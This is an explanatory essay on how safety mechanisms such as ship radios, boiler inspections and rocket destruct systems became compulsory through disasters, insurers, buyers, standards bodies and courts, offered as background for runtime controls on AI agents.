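# How safety mechanisms become mandatory in new engineering industries, and what this suggests for runtime controls on AI agents

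## Five ways a safety mechanism becomes compulsory

A safety mechanism is a device, program or built-in procedure that prevents or limits harm when the main system or its operator fails. Examples include the valve that lets steam out of an over-pressured boiler, the destruct system that ends the flight of a stray rocket, and the kill switch that halts a trading program. Engineers have often had a working mechanism for years or decades before anyone had to fit it. In some industries a legislature made the mechanism compulsory after a disaster, while in others an insurer, a large customer, a committee of engineers or a judge did so before any legislature did.

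A safety mechanism is a specific part or step with a specific protective job, so a rule can name it and an inspector can check that it is there. General good practice, such as using thicker boiler plate or training a ship's crew well, also makes failure less likely, but it is not a safety mechanism in this sense. Some industries define the term more narrowly. FAME's *Safety mechanism* (2025), an entry in a glossary for automated driving, reproduces the definition from ISO 26262, the international standard for safety-related electronics in cars. Under that definition, a safety mechanism is a technical solution that detects or tolerates faults, or controls failures, so that the system keeps working as intended or reaches a safe state. The broader meaning also includes protection against an operator's mistakes.

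The same history may now be starting for AI agents. These are systems built on an AI model that carry out a task by taking actions, such as running code, sending email or making payments. A runtime control is a safety mechanism that acts while an agent is working, such as a limit on its permissions, a requirement that a person approve an action, a monitor that can block actions, a log or a stop command.

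### Mandatory in law and mandatory in practice

A mechanism is mandatory in law when a statute, regulation or licence requires it and omitting it carries a penalty. Ship radio in the United States is an early example. *An Act to require apparatus and operators for radio communication* (1910) made it unlawful for an ocean-going passenger steamer carrying fifty or more people to leave an American port without a skilled operator and a working radio that could reach at least 100 miles. The master faced a fine of up to $5,000 for each departure, and the government could enforce the fine against the ship itself. Steamers that ran only between ports less than 200 miles apart were exempt.

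A mechanism is mandatory in practice when no law requires it but a firm without it cannot get insurance, customers, access or a defence in court. The pressure often comes from a gatekeeper whose refusal can stop the activity, such as a launch range, a broker, an insurer, a large buyer, or a regulator that must approve a product before sale. A refusal matters more when the firm has few alternatives. A factory turned down by one insurer may find another, but a rocket company with only one available range must accept that range's terms to launch.

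### Accidents and legislatures

The most familiar route begins with a visible disaster. An inquiry or the press then attributes the harm to a missing mechanism, or points out that a mechanism worked and that other operators lack it. This gives legislators a pressing reason to act, and they write a statute that names the mechanism, sets a penalty and assigns an agency to enforce it.

Radio went through this sequence twice. *June 1910*, a short history by the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, attributes the first act to the wreck of the SS Republic in 1909, when a radio distress call saved 1,200 lives. That 1910 act required only one operator per ship and did not cover cargo ships. The Titanic sank in April 1912. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the investigation found that radio interference had contributed to delays in the rescue, and Congress responded with a law on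 transmissions and changes to the 1910 act. The amended act, passed that July, required most ships to carry at least two operators, so that one was always on duty, and a backup power supply that could run the transmitter for four hours. It also covered ocean cargo steamers from July 1913.

Disasters do not reliably lead to regulation, though. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), a chapter in a book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes, suggests that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy produced no significant regulatory change. The Acid Rain Program of 1990 was created without a preceding crisis. The chapter adds that knowing a crisis came before a law does not explain how the crisis led to the law. Its own cases are ones where some regulation typically did follow, so they are suited to studying how rules change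 after a crisis but cannot show how often a crisis changes them.

### Insurers

An insurer has a direct interest in safety mechanisms because it would otherwise pay for the losses they prevent. In the simplest case, a firm needs cover, the insurer works out which precautions reduce claims, and it then charges less if the firm has the mechanism or refuses cover if it doesn't. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), insurers can set each firm's premium by its own risk, leave part of every loss with the firm through a deductible, monitor its behaviour, make cover conditional on particular safety practices, and refuse a claim when the firm has broken the terms. They can also pay for safety research and lobby governments for stricter rules, so a requirement that begins in an insurance policy may end up in a statute.

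Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, and so has a stake in the argument, but the article also presents the opposing evidence. Insurance by itself weakens the incentive to take care, which economists call moral hazard, so it improves safety only if the insurer's efforts more than offset that effect. Critics have documented insurers that underpriced risk to win market share, failed to coordinate with each other, or encouraged clients to comply superficially. Because insurers compete, one that insists on a costly mechanism can lose the customer to a rival that does not.

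### Buyers

A large buyer can require a mechanism by refusing to buy products without it. The seller adds the mechanism to keep the order and, having already paid for the design, may find it easier to include it for every customer. Regulators can later copy the buyer's purchasing specification, as happened with American cars.

Private motorists had not created much demand for safety features. Weingroff (2021), in *A Moment in Time*, a history of the 1966 car safety laws, recounts that Ford marketed a car with many safety features in 1956, but it sold poorly and the industry then stopped advertising safety. In *Public Law 88-515* (1964), the U.S. Congress barred federal bodies from buying passenger vehicles that lacked the safety devices specified by the head of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency. The GSA had a year to publish its first standards,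 and the ban took effect a year and ninety days after publication. The law exempted military tactical vehicles and did not restrict what manufacturers could sell to the public.

That freedom ended with the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of September 1966, which required the new road safety regulator to base its first rules on existing standards, some of which the GSA already had. Schneider, the regulator's acting chief counsel, wrote to a lawyer that the rule on fuel tanks, in force from 1 January 1968, came from a GSA standard that had taken effect on 13 October 1967. The regulator left out the GSA's rear-end crash test at 15 miles per hour and covered fuel tank connections instead. *FMVSS Interpretation* (Carter, 1972), another letter from the regulator, traces a paragraph of a different early rule to a GSA standard published in July 1966, two months before the president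 signed the act.

The purchasing rules supplied wording, but as Weingroff describes, the political pressure for the 1966 act came from Senate hearings, Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and public anger at the news that General Motors had hired private investigators to look into Nader's life.

### Standards bodies

A consensus standard is a technical document that a committee of engineers, firms and officials has agreed on. It describes a safety mechanism and how to test it. The standard is voluntary at first, and some firms adopt it. Then a party with power over firms starts to use it. A buyer may write it into a contract, or a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful firm would have done.

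Governments can also make a standard binding by naming it in a law or regulation, a technique known as incorporation by reference. According to the Federal Register, the official journal of US government rules, agencies use it mainly to make privately developed standards enforceable, and the named text then has the force of law as though the government had printed it in full. The public must generally pay for a copy of the standard. Bremer (2022), in a teaching guide for law schools, cites a federal database that lists more than 17,000 incorporations of private standards in federal regulations.

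A standard may carry some legal weight even if no regulation names it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards in the United States, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, already carry such weight because American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice and not merely by common practice. The paper cites a case about two tugboats as an example.

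### Courts

A court can make a mechanism mandatory in practice by finding a firm negligent for leaving it out. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm to someone else. The injured party sues and shows that the mechanism would have prevented the loss, the judge finds that omitting it was unreasonable, and the defendant pays. Other firms in the trade can then expect to lose similar suits, so fitting the mechanism becomes cheaper than leaving it out.

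In March 1928 the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose left Hampton Roads, Virginia, each towing three barges of coal north. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, at about midnight on 8 March in fair weather. They met a gale the next day off Atlantic City, and the last barge in each tow sank on 10 March after the tugs had taken off the crews. Four other tugs on the same run had put into the Breakwater. The three of their masters who testified had all received radio forecasts of strengthening easterly winds. The Hooper and the Montrose had radios too, but these belonged to the masters (one was home-made) and neither worked properly. Both masters admitted that they would probably have sheltered at the Breakwater if they had heard the forecasts.

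No statute required the tugs to have a receiver. The radio law still covered only steamers carrying fifty or more people, and was meant for sending and hearing distress calls, not for receiving weather forecasts. In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.*, the trial judge, Coxe, found against the tugs anyway, largely because of custom. One tug master had testified that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs carried radios. Although many of the sets belonged to the masters, Coxe considered the practice close to universal and concluded that owners had a duty to supply working sets.

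The tug owner appealed and lost, though Learned Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, reached that result by different reasoning. Hand considered only the radios that owners supplied, not those that masters brought aboard, and found that just one towing line supplied its tugs with them. There was therefore no general custom to apply, but Hand thought none was necessary, because an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". An adequate radio was cheap, reasonably reliable if maintained, and received twice-daily forecasts that a tug could not get any other way. Without one, the tugs were unseaworthy, meaning unfit for the service they had undertaken. The barges were also unseaworthy, because they leaked and their pumps failed, so the tug owner owed only half the value of each barge.

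Later summaries tend to overstate the ruling. Kierans and colleagues say that tugs commonly went without radios at the time, and that the court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. But Hand wrote that some tugs had radios and some did not, and that where some in a trade have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say they were right. He added that some precautions are so imperative that even universal neglect is no excuse, but the decision did not depend on that. The ruling is safest to cite as authority for requiring a mechanism that part of an industry already uses.

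The explicit weighing of cost against risk came fifteen years later, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), another of Hand's opinions. The barge Anna C, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier in January 1944 after men from a tug had adjusted her lines. She hit a tanker's propeller and sank, because her attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when:

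B < P × L

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a working radio costs a tug owner $200 a year, and a tug without one has a 1 in 100 chance each year of losing a $50,000 tow in a storm that a forecast would have predicted. The expected loss is 0.01 × $50,000, or $500 a year, which is more than the radio costs, so the owner should have one. If the radio cost $800 a year, the formula would not require it. The expected loss should include only losses that the precaution would prevent. If masters heeded the forecast half the time, the radio would prevent $250 of expected losses a year, only slightly more than its $200 cost.

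Hand put no figures into the formula. The Second Circuit held only that, in a harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges, the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours unless there was some excuse. It left open whether anyone had to be there at night. The owner recovered the collision damage in full, because nobody aboard could have stopped the barge from breaking loose. But it had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking, where an attendant would have made a difference.

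The formula leaves out some limits on the pressure courts can exert. Courts act after the harm, and only if someone sues. The threat of damages also has little effect on a firm with too few assets to pay them.

### Comparing the cases

Real histories mix these routes, as the fuel tank rule did when it passed from a purchasing standard into general law. Five questions make it possible to compare one industry with another:

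- When did the mechanism become available, in the sense that a firm could buy one that worked at a bearable price?
- Who first demanded it?
- What power did they have to insist?
- When did the law follow, if it ever did?
- What did the mechanism achieve once firms had to have it?

The last question is usually the hardest to answer. The rescue of 1,200 people from the Republic is good evidence that ship radio worked, but the Republic carried its radio before any American law required one. To measure what the 1910 act achieved, we would need to know how many other ships would have sailed without radio if the act had not passed.

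## Steam boilers: disasters, an insurer and an engineering code

Steam boilers powered the boats and factories of the nineteenth-century United States, and they exploded so often that they prompted the first federal safety law, which Congress passed in 1838 and which covered only steamboats. Boilers on land were first inspected by a private insurer, founded in 1866. Massachusetts wrote detailed rules for them only after a factory explosion in 1905, and South Carolina had no boiler law until 2005.

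### How a boiler fails

A boiler heats water in a closed metal vessel, and the water keeps the metal cool enough to hold its strength. If the water level falls and exposes heated plates or flues (pipes that carry hot gas through the water), the metal softens and can tear at a pressure it would normally withstand. A boiler can also burst because corrosion or a crack has weakened a plate, or because the pressure climbs too high, for instance when a crew weighs down the safety valve. Once the metal tears, the pressure drops suddenly and much of the hot water turns to steam at once, with enough force to wreck a boat or a building.

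No single mechanism covers all of these failures. A weight or spring holds the safety valve shut until the pressure reaches a set limit, so the valve doesn't protect against a plate overheating at ordinary pressure. Engineers also need to know the water level. They first used try-cocks, taps at different heights that let out either water or steam, and from about 1850 also glass tube gauges. A fusible plug is a piece of metal with a low melting point, placed where water normally covers it. If the water drops too far, the plug melts and lets steam escape. Inspectors look for corrosion, scale and cracks. They can also do a hydrostatic test, filling the boiler with cold water and raising the pressure above the boiler's working level. A weak boiler then splits with little violence, because water hardly compresses.

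Steamboat boilers were prone to running low on water. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that the pump feeding the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning at the dock to save time, and the water level in the boilers sank. The overwhelming majority of explosions happened at or near docks. The remedy was the "doctor pump", which could feed the boilers while the boat stood still, but it came into wide use only in the years just before 1852.

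### The experiments and the Act of 1838

For a long time engineers disagreed about why boilers exploded. One theory was that water in the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. After the steamboat Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis in 1830 and killed about 60 people, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, led the work from 1831 to 1836, and his team blew up test boilers in a quarry.

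The experiments disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler can explode without any sudden rise in pressure. The team also found that the more water they injected into a hot, dry boiler, the further the pressure fell. Many engineers had believed that the water would flash into steam and burst the boiler. But the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it. The findings reached a wider audience in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents published 10,000 copies of long abstracts.

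Congress acted sooner than that. The Senate had already passed a safety bill when the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing about 150 people, and the disaster prompted the House to act too. *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* (1838), usually called the Steamboat Act, required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. A local federal judge appointed the inspectors, and the owner paid each of them $5 per inspection. Inspectors had to certify that the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the Act set no test for this. Langlois and colleagues describe many of the inspections as perfunctory or fraudulent.

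The Act also required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped. That kept the pressure down but used up water, and a pump on the main shaft could not replace the loss until the boat moved again. In lawsuits, an explosion counted as evidence of negligence under the Act unless the owner could show otherwise. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

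### The Act of 1852

On 30 August 1852, Congress replaced this system with the Steamboat Act, 33 days after at least 70 people died in the loss of the Henry Clay on the Hudson River. Western steamboat owners had wanted a new inspection system, while east coast owners tended to oppose the bill. The act dealt with most of the gaps in the earlier law.

| | 1838 Act | 1852 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of inspectors | A local federal judge | A customs officer, a judge and a supervising inspector, with the Treasury's approval |
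| Inspectors' pay | $5 per inspection, from the owner | A fixed salary; owners pay $20 to $35 a year to the government |
| Boiler test | None specified | A yearly hydrostatic test, at 1.5 times working pressure for high-pressure boilers |
| Safety valve | Crews must open it at stops | Crews may not obstruct it; inspectors may put one valve out of their reach |
| Water supply | No rule | Must be ample whether or not the boat is moving |
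| Engineers | Owners must hire "experienced and skilful" ones | Inspectors examine and license them each year |

The new law capped the working pressure of a standard boiler at 110 pounds per square inch and required water and steam gauges. An engineer who let the water fall too low faced a $100 fine, and prison if the boiler then exploded. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors, who oversaw the local boards and met at least once a year to write common rules. The law covered passenger steamers but exempted ferries, tugs and small canal boats.

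### The Evans safety guard

The 1852 Act also required fusible metal on the flues of high-pressure boilers, and the Treasury tried to meet this requirement with one patented device, the safety guard that Cadwallader Evans, son of the inventor Oliver Evans, had perfected in 1850. Its alloy melted when the boiler grew too hot, warning the engineer without anyone having to watch a gauge. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) quotes Thomas Haldeman, a steamboat captain who saw the Knoxville explode at New Orleans in December 1850. Haldeman urged Congress to make the guard compulsory and offered to stand over any boilers that carried one.

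By 1855 the Treasury had installed the guard on hundreds of steamboats. Officials valued it because it worked automatically and so protected passengers from careless or badly trained engineers. Engineers disliked it for the same reason. They felt it took away control of their machinery, and called the guards "humbug" and "intolerable nuisances". They began to resist openly in 1859, and by the early 1860s their resistance had ended the guard's use.

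Bernhardt concludes that the guard apparently did not work well, which suggests that professional pride was not the only reason for this. Steam at 110 pounds per square inch is about 344°F, and at 120 pounds about 350°F, so an alloy whose melting point was off by only a few degrees would melt too early or too late. Government and academic chemists spent years trying to make an accurate one. Officials had made the guard standard equipment before it was reliable, and they needed the cooperation of the engineers who had to deal with its faults.

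### Did the law make steamboats safer?

The historian John Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), presented federal regulation as the answer to a system of self-interest that had failed to protect the public. Langlois and fellow economists tested whether that system had been failing. They counted boiler explosions on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and connected waters) from 1825 to 1860, using directories of lost steamboats to correct the newspaper reports that earlier historians had relied on. They divided the count by person-miles, the estimated total distance that passengers and crew travelled.

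By this measure, travel was getting safer well before 1852. The rate fell from 0.080 explosions per million person-miles in 1825 to 0.024 in 1838 and 0.0079 in 1852. It then dropped to 0.0022 in 1853, the first year the new Act applied in full on these rivers. Multiplying the rates by the traffic gives 16 explosions in 1852, 5 in 1853 and 10 in 1854, so the year-to-year changes rest on very few events. Longer periods are more convincing, as the same calculation gives 103 explosions in the eight years up to 1852 and 47 in the eight years after, even though traffic was about 70 per cent higher in the later period.

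Langlois and colleagues also tested the drop with a regression that allowed for the long-term trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board, and still found a fall of about 65 per cent after 1852. When they assumed instead that the law had started in 1848 or 1850, the effect disappeared. To estimate what would have happened without the Act, they projected the earlier trend forward. The projected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate by 1860 (0.0037 against 0.0022).

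They found no significant effect from the 1838 Act, though they did not publish that regression. The raw figures leave some doubt, because the rate fell by more than half, from an average of 0.023 in the six years up to 1838 to 0.010 in the six years after. But it had already been as low as 0.009 in 1832, before any federal law, so the Act may have had nothing to do with the later fall.

The data cannot show which part of the 1852 Act worked. Langlois and colleagues give particular credit to the hydrostatic tests, but licensing, salaried inspectors and the rule on water supply all began within a few months of each other. Doctor pumps and glass gauges were also spreading around the same time, and may account for some of the drop. The paper also suggests that federal research may have mattered more than regulation, but its regressions don't measure research. Its figures leave out eastern waters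 and deaths from fires or collisions.

On this evidence, Burke was right that regulation helped, at least from 1852, but the earlier system was not getting more dangerous per mile travelled. The public had reason to think it was, because traffic was growing so fast that total deaths rose. The same data imply that explosions killed about 640 people on the western rivers from 1850 to 1852, more than in any earlier three years on record.

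The worst disaster happened despite the 1852 Act. In April 1865 the Sultana exploded near Memphis with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, killing about 1,700. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, blames corruption and patchy local enforcement. Congress responded in 1871 with a law that centralised the inspection service and extended licensing to ship masters.

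Lindsey argues that the 1838 Act failed largely because it left the details of inspection for later. Lindsey sees the same flaw in S.B. 1047, a California bill on advanced AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024, because it left key technical details to a state agency and a new board. The 1852 Act weakens this comparison, since it also left rule-making to its supervising inspectors, and explosions fell. The more serious problems with the 1838 Act seem to have been that it required no test and that inspectors' only income came from the owners they inspected.

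### Inspection sold with insurance

The steamboat laws did not cover factories. In 1854 a boiler exploded at the Fales & Gray works in Hartford, Connecticut, and a jury blamed an employee for letting the water run low. According to the local history article *Fales & Gray Explosion Underscores Need for a Hartford Hospital*, the state took another ten years to pass an inspection law.

In 1857 some Hartford businessmen formed a discussion club that often talked about boiler explosions and took up a private solution, selling inspection and insurance together. The club led to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB), which opened on 30 June 1866. According to HSB's own history, the reasoning was that inspections would make boilers safer, while insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspections and would guarantee their quality. Both services already existed in England,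 where a Manchester association began inspecting boilers in 1855 and another company added insurance in 1859.

According to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written around 1916, Hartford at first charged between 1 and 1.5 per cent of the sum insured each year. A plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover would pay $40, or $60 at higher steam pressures. Inspection used up about half of all premiums, but Fitch warned that cutting it could raise losses by far more than it saved. From 1906 to 1915 inspectors found almost 1.7 million defects, about a tenth of them dangerous.

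Hartford also influenced how manufacturers built new boilers. It issued design standards in 1888, and the boiler makers' trade association adopted them the next year. Hartford had no American competitor until 1883, so for 17 years an owner who disliked its terms could not go to a more lenient insurer.

But insurance was voluntary, and many owners went without it. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts 159 boiler explosions in 1880. In the 1890s the boiler makers' association campaigned for inspection laws in various states, but failed every time. Meier (1903), in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*, recalls that legislators did not want to burden people who used portable boilers on farms and at oil wells. The owners who most needed inspection opposed it most violently. Meier counted 1,985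 explosions in country districts from 1886 to 1896 and only 157 in cities and towns, which used far more steam power.

### The Grover boiler

On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Part of the building collapsed and caught fire, and 58 people died.

Hartford had insured and inspected this boiler for its whole life, according to *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), an account in the insurer's own magazine, *The Locomotive*. An inspector first examined the boiler at the maker's shop in October 1891 and tested it at 150 pounds per square inch. At the last internal inspection, on 28 December 1904, the inspector found no defects and passed it as perfectly safe. As far as the records show, the factory did not use the boiler again until 19 March, the day before it exploded.

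The likely cause was a crack in a lap joint, where the edge of one plate overlaps the next and rivets hold the two together. Such a crack starts on the inner face, between the plates, and stays hidden unless it breaks through the plate or reaches a rivet hole. Low water was not the cause, since investigators found the boiler's fusible plug, which Massachusetts already required, intact. That finding also contradicts a later account that the boiler overheated.

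The Locomotive had an obvious interest in clearing its inspector, but the inquest supported its account. Five boiler experts, two of them state inspectors, testified that no known test could find such a crack. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and said the moral blame lay with whoever devised this type of boiler.

Private inspection could find many faults, but it could not make up for a design that hid them. Inspectors already knew that lap joints cracked, and boilers with butted plates, which meet edge to edge, had been available since before 1900. An insurer could have refused to cover lap-joint boilers or charged more for them, but it may have had little reason to. Fitch reports that until a few years before 1916 insurers considered about $5,000 a proper amount of cover for each boiler, while the Brockton explosion destroyed about $250,000 of property. If the Grover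 policy was typical, most of the loss fell on people other than the insurer.

### From Massachusetts to a national code

After the Brockton explosion, the Massachusetts legislature created a five-member Board of Boiler Rules. The board published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. Unlike an insurer's standards, these rules applied to every boiler owner the law covered, insured or not.

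Ohio, Michigan and other states then wrote their own rules, so a boiler that was legal in one state might be illegal in the next. Brennan, in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, quotes an official of a group that lobbied for uniform laws, who had seen a boiler with 22 different stamps. Manufacturers now had a strong reason to want a single national set of rules.

In 1911, ASME set up a committee to write a boiler code. The committee included two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, two professors and an insurance engineer. It produced a 114-page consensus standard, the 1914 edition of the Boiler Code, which ASME published in 1915.

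California made the 1914 edition binding by incorporating it by reference. Only western boiler makers objected, because they feared that eastern firms would take over the market. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Century Jurisdiction*, the state's leading manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the ten years before, at 30 per cent lower cost. In 1919 state officials formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors so that a boiler approved in one state could be accepted in others.

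It is hard to say how many explosions the code prevented. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to it outstanding, but gives no figures for the years before and after the code was introduced. Fitch offers a hint from railway locomotives, which were mostly uninsured and had a terrible record. Their boilers exploded noticeably less often once a federal commission began to regulate them, though that observation covered only a year or two.

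### Why South Carolina waited until 2005

South Carolina was the last state without a law on pressure equipment. Over 30 years, 27 legislators sponsored 20 bills, and the first 19 died in committee. The National Board, which campaigned for the law, explained these failures in its *Bulletin* in 2005. Businesses that used the equipment opposed any new regulation, and a state senate rule let a single senator block a bill. The bills' supporters mostly wrote letters and testified at hearings, and apparently did not formally meet with the businesses until 2004. They also lacked accident statistics, because without a law nobody had to report accidents.

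The bill that finally succeeded left out pressure vessels, which are tanks that hold gas or liquid under pressure without a fire to heat them. Users of these tanks had resisted regulation the most, and opposition dropped away once the bill excluded them. After the senate passed the bill, a boiler explosion in the state capital killed Tommy Jarvis, a 47-year-old boiler operator, and his family pressed legislators and the governor to support the bill. The governor had promised to resist excessive regulation and was reportedly considering a veto, but let the bill become law without signing it on 18 May 2005.

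A death helped the bill through its last stages, but the compromise that made the bill possible came earlier. The law also built on the private system that had since developed. New boilers must meet the ASME code or another nationally recognised one, and owners can prove that a boiler has passed inspection by filing an insurer's certificate.

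## Rockets: the launch range that would not allow flight without a destruct system

Until the states passed inspection laws, the owner of a factory boiler could light it without permission. But a rocket needs a launch range, an area cleared for flights and equipped to track them. In the United States, the armed forces owned the main ranges and could refuse to allow a launch.

Range safety is the work of protecting people from rockets that fail in flight. Its best-known mechanism is flight termination, which ends a flight before the rocket can reach a populated place, either by shutting down the engines or by breaking up the rocket with explosives. Military ranges required flight termination decades before federal regulations required it for commercial launches.

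### The White Sands rockets of May 1947

After the Second World War, the US Army test-fired captured German V-2 rockets at White Sands Proving Ground in New Mexico. On 15 May 1947 one came down three miles from the town of Alamogordo. Two weeks later another rocket flew south instead of north, passed over El Paso in Texas and crashed near a cemetery outside Ciudad Juárez in Mexico. It left a crater 24 feet deep but injured nobody.

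Time magazine profiled the range's flight safety officer, Herbert Karsch, while V-2s were still flying there. According to the profile, the diplomatic trouble over Juárez led the range's commanders to tell Karsch to find a way to control stray rockets. Karsch had two observers watch each flight by telescope through screens marked with curved lines. If the rocket crossed a line, Karsch could send a radio signal that cut off its fuel. A second signal, for worse cases, blew off the nose so the rocket might fall nearby at low speed. Later, an analogue computer predicted where each rocket would land.

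Accounts of the Juárez crash disagree about the rocket. The El Paso Times report from the next day, reprinted in 2nd Life Media Alamogordo's *History*, called it a V-2, and Time and NASA do too. White Eagle Aerospace and the aviation historian Swopes identify it as a Hermes II, a V-2 modified to carry an experimental ramjet engine. A reporter in 1947 might not have known the difference. But David Barton, in a reader comment on White Eagle's article, recalls tracking the flight for the Army and says it was a standard V-2.

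It is also unclear whether the range could have stopped the rocket. In White Eagle's account, the safety officer had a destruct button, but a project scientist physically kept the officer from pressing it. Swopes also says someone prevented the officer from acting. Time presents the radio signals as part of the system Karsch devised afterwards. The accounts would be consistent if the range already had a simple cutoff in May 1947 and Karsch added a reliable way to decide when to use it. That is only a guess, and White Eagle's account dates from 64 years after the crash.

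In either case, the Army acted after two accidents that killed nobody, whereas steamboat boilers had killed hundreds before Congress passed an effective law. The Army had a more direct interest in preventing the next accident because it owned the range and had to apologise to Mexico, and the United States paid for the damage.

### A condition of launch

The Air Force and NASA later developed detailed safety requirements for their ranges. Companies had to meet them to launch there, which made each range a gatekeeper, much as a cloud provider might be for AI agents. The range would also have to answer for a disaster, so it had good reason to enforce the requirements.

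Wilde (2019), in *FAA Proposed Consequence Protection Criteria for Flight Safety Systems and Flight Abort*, describes a traditional destruct system. The rocket carries a radio receiver and explosive charges. Radar and signals from the rocket show its position, speed and condition, and computers on the ground plot where it would come down. A flight control officer watches the plot on a map marked with "destruct lines". If the rocket crosses a line, the officer sends the command to destroy it.

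Destroying the rocket in the air disperses its propellant. An intact rocket with full tanks would usually explode when it hit the ground, endangering a much larger area than falling debris does. Federal rules also required at least two independent sources of tracking data, one of them separate from the rocket's guidance system. Otherwise, a guidance fault that sent the rocket off course could also make it appear to be on course.

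Wilde, an engineer at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), wrote in 2019 that no American space launch had ever seriously injured or killed a member of the public, even though some rockets failed. The most reliable expendable rockets failed about 1 per cent of the time. New rockets from experienced manufacturers failed on about 30 per cent of their early flights, and those from newcomers about twice as often. The safety record is not due to flight termination alone, because ranges also clear people from danger areas and send most rockets out over the ocean.

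### The 2006 rule

The Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 gave the Department of Transportation responsibility for licensing private launches, and the FAA now does this work on its behalf. In 2006 the FAA wrote the federal ranges' practice into its regulations as Part 417. For companies launching from a military range, Part 417 largely repeated what the range already required. It made more difference at commercial launch sites, where there might be no military range to impose those requirements.

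Part 417 required an expendable rocket to have a flight safety system if any hazard from it could reach a protected area at any time during flight. The system includes the termination equipment on the rocket and the means of tracking the rocket and deciding when to terminate its flight. Hazards from a rocket powerful enough to reach orbit can almost always reach a protected area, so in practice every expendable orbital rocket needed a highly reliable system. Wilde calls this a "one-size-fits-all approach". For reusable vehicles, the FAA instead reviewed the operator's process for controlling hazards.

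By then, destruct systems had been in use for more than half a century. Rocket companies had been fitting them to get access to the ranges, so the FAA did not have to invent a technology or persuade a reluctant industry to try it.

### Part 450 and conditional expected casualties

In 2018 the president ordered a single licence for all types of commercial launch and re-entry, with rules based on performance instead of prescribed equipment. The FAA issued the resulting rule, Part 450, in December 2020, and it took effect in March 2021. It links the need for a flight safety system to the harm a failure could do.

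The older measure of risk is expected casualties (Ec), the average number of people a launch would seriously injure or kill if the operator could repeat it many times. Part 450 limits Ec to 0.0001 per launch for the general public, or one casualty in 10,000 launches. Ec weights the harm from each failure by its probability, so a fairly reliable rocket could meet the limit even if one of its rare failures would be disastrous.

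Conditional expected casualties (CEc) leave out that chance. They are the casualties to expect if a given failure happens. The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), its guidance on the calculation, gives the formula:

CEc = expected casualties from the failure ÷ probability of the failure

The operator calculates this separately for each reasonably foreseeable type of failure, such as a loss of steering or an explosion, and normally for each second of flight. The calculation counts only people in "uncontrolled areas", broadly, places where neither the operator nor the launch site controls access. The operator must also assume that no flight safety system activates, since the purpose is to find out whether the rocket needs one.

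The highest result determines what the rocket must carry:

| Highest CEc | Flight safety system required | Reliability at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | None | Not applicable |
| Above 0.001, up to 0.01 | Reduced-reliability system | At least 0.900 |
| Above 0.01 | Highly reliable system | At least 0.999 |

The 0.900 figure comes from the FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), draft guidance that describes one acceptable way of meeting the rule.

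In an example with invented numbers, a rocket loses steering 60 seconds after launch and breaks up into 200 dangerous fragments. Each has a 1 per cent chance of landing in a nearby town, so on average two do. The town has 1,000 people spread evenly over 4 million square metres, and each fragment seriously injures anyone within an area of 10 square metres. Each fragment that lands in the town therefore injures an average of 1,000 × 10 ÷ 4,000,000, or 0.0025, people. With two fragments, the CEc is 0.005, so the rocket needs at least a reduced-reliability system.

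If the chance of losing steering in that second is 1 in 10,000, the failure adds 0.005 × 0.0001, or 0.0000005, to the expected casualties for the launch, which is half a per cent of the permitted total. Making the steering ten times more reliable would cut this contribution to a tenth, but the CEc would still be 0.005.

The operator can lower the CEc only by reducing the harm the failure would cause. A flight path further from the town might cut each fragment's chance of landing there to 0.1 per cent. The CEc would then be 0.0005, and this failure would no longer require a system. If instead the town had 5,000 people in the same area, the CEc would be 0.025, and the rocket would need a highly reliable system.

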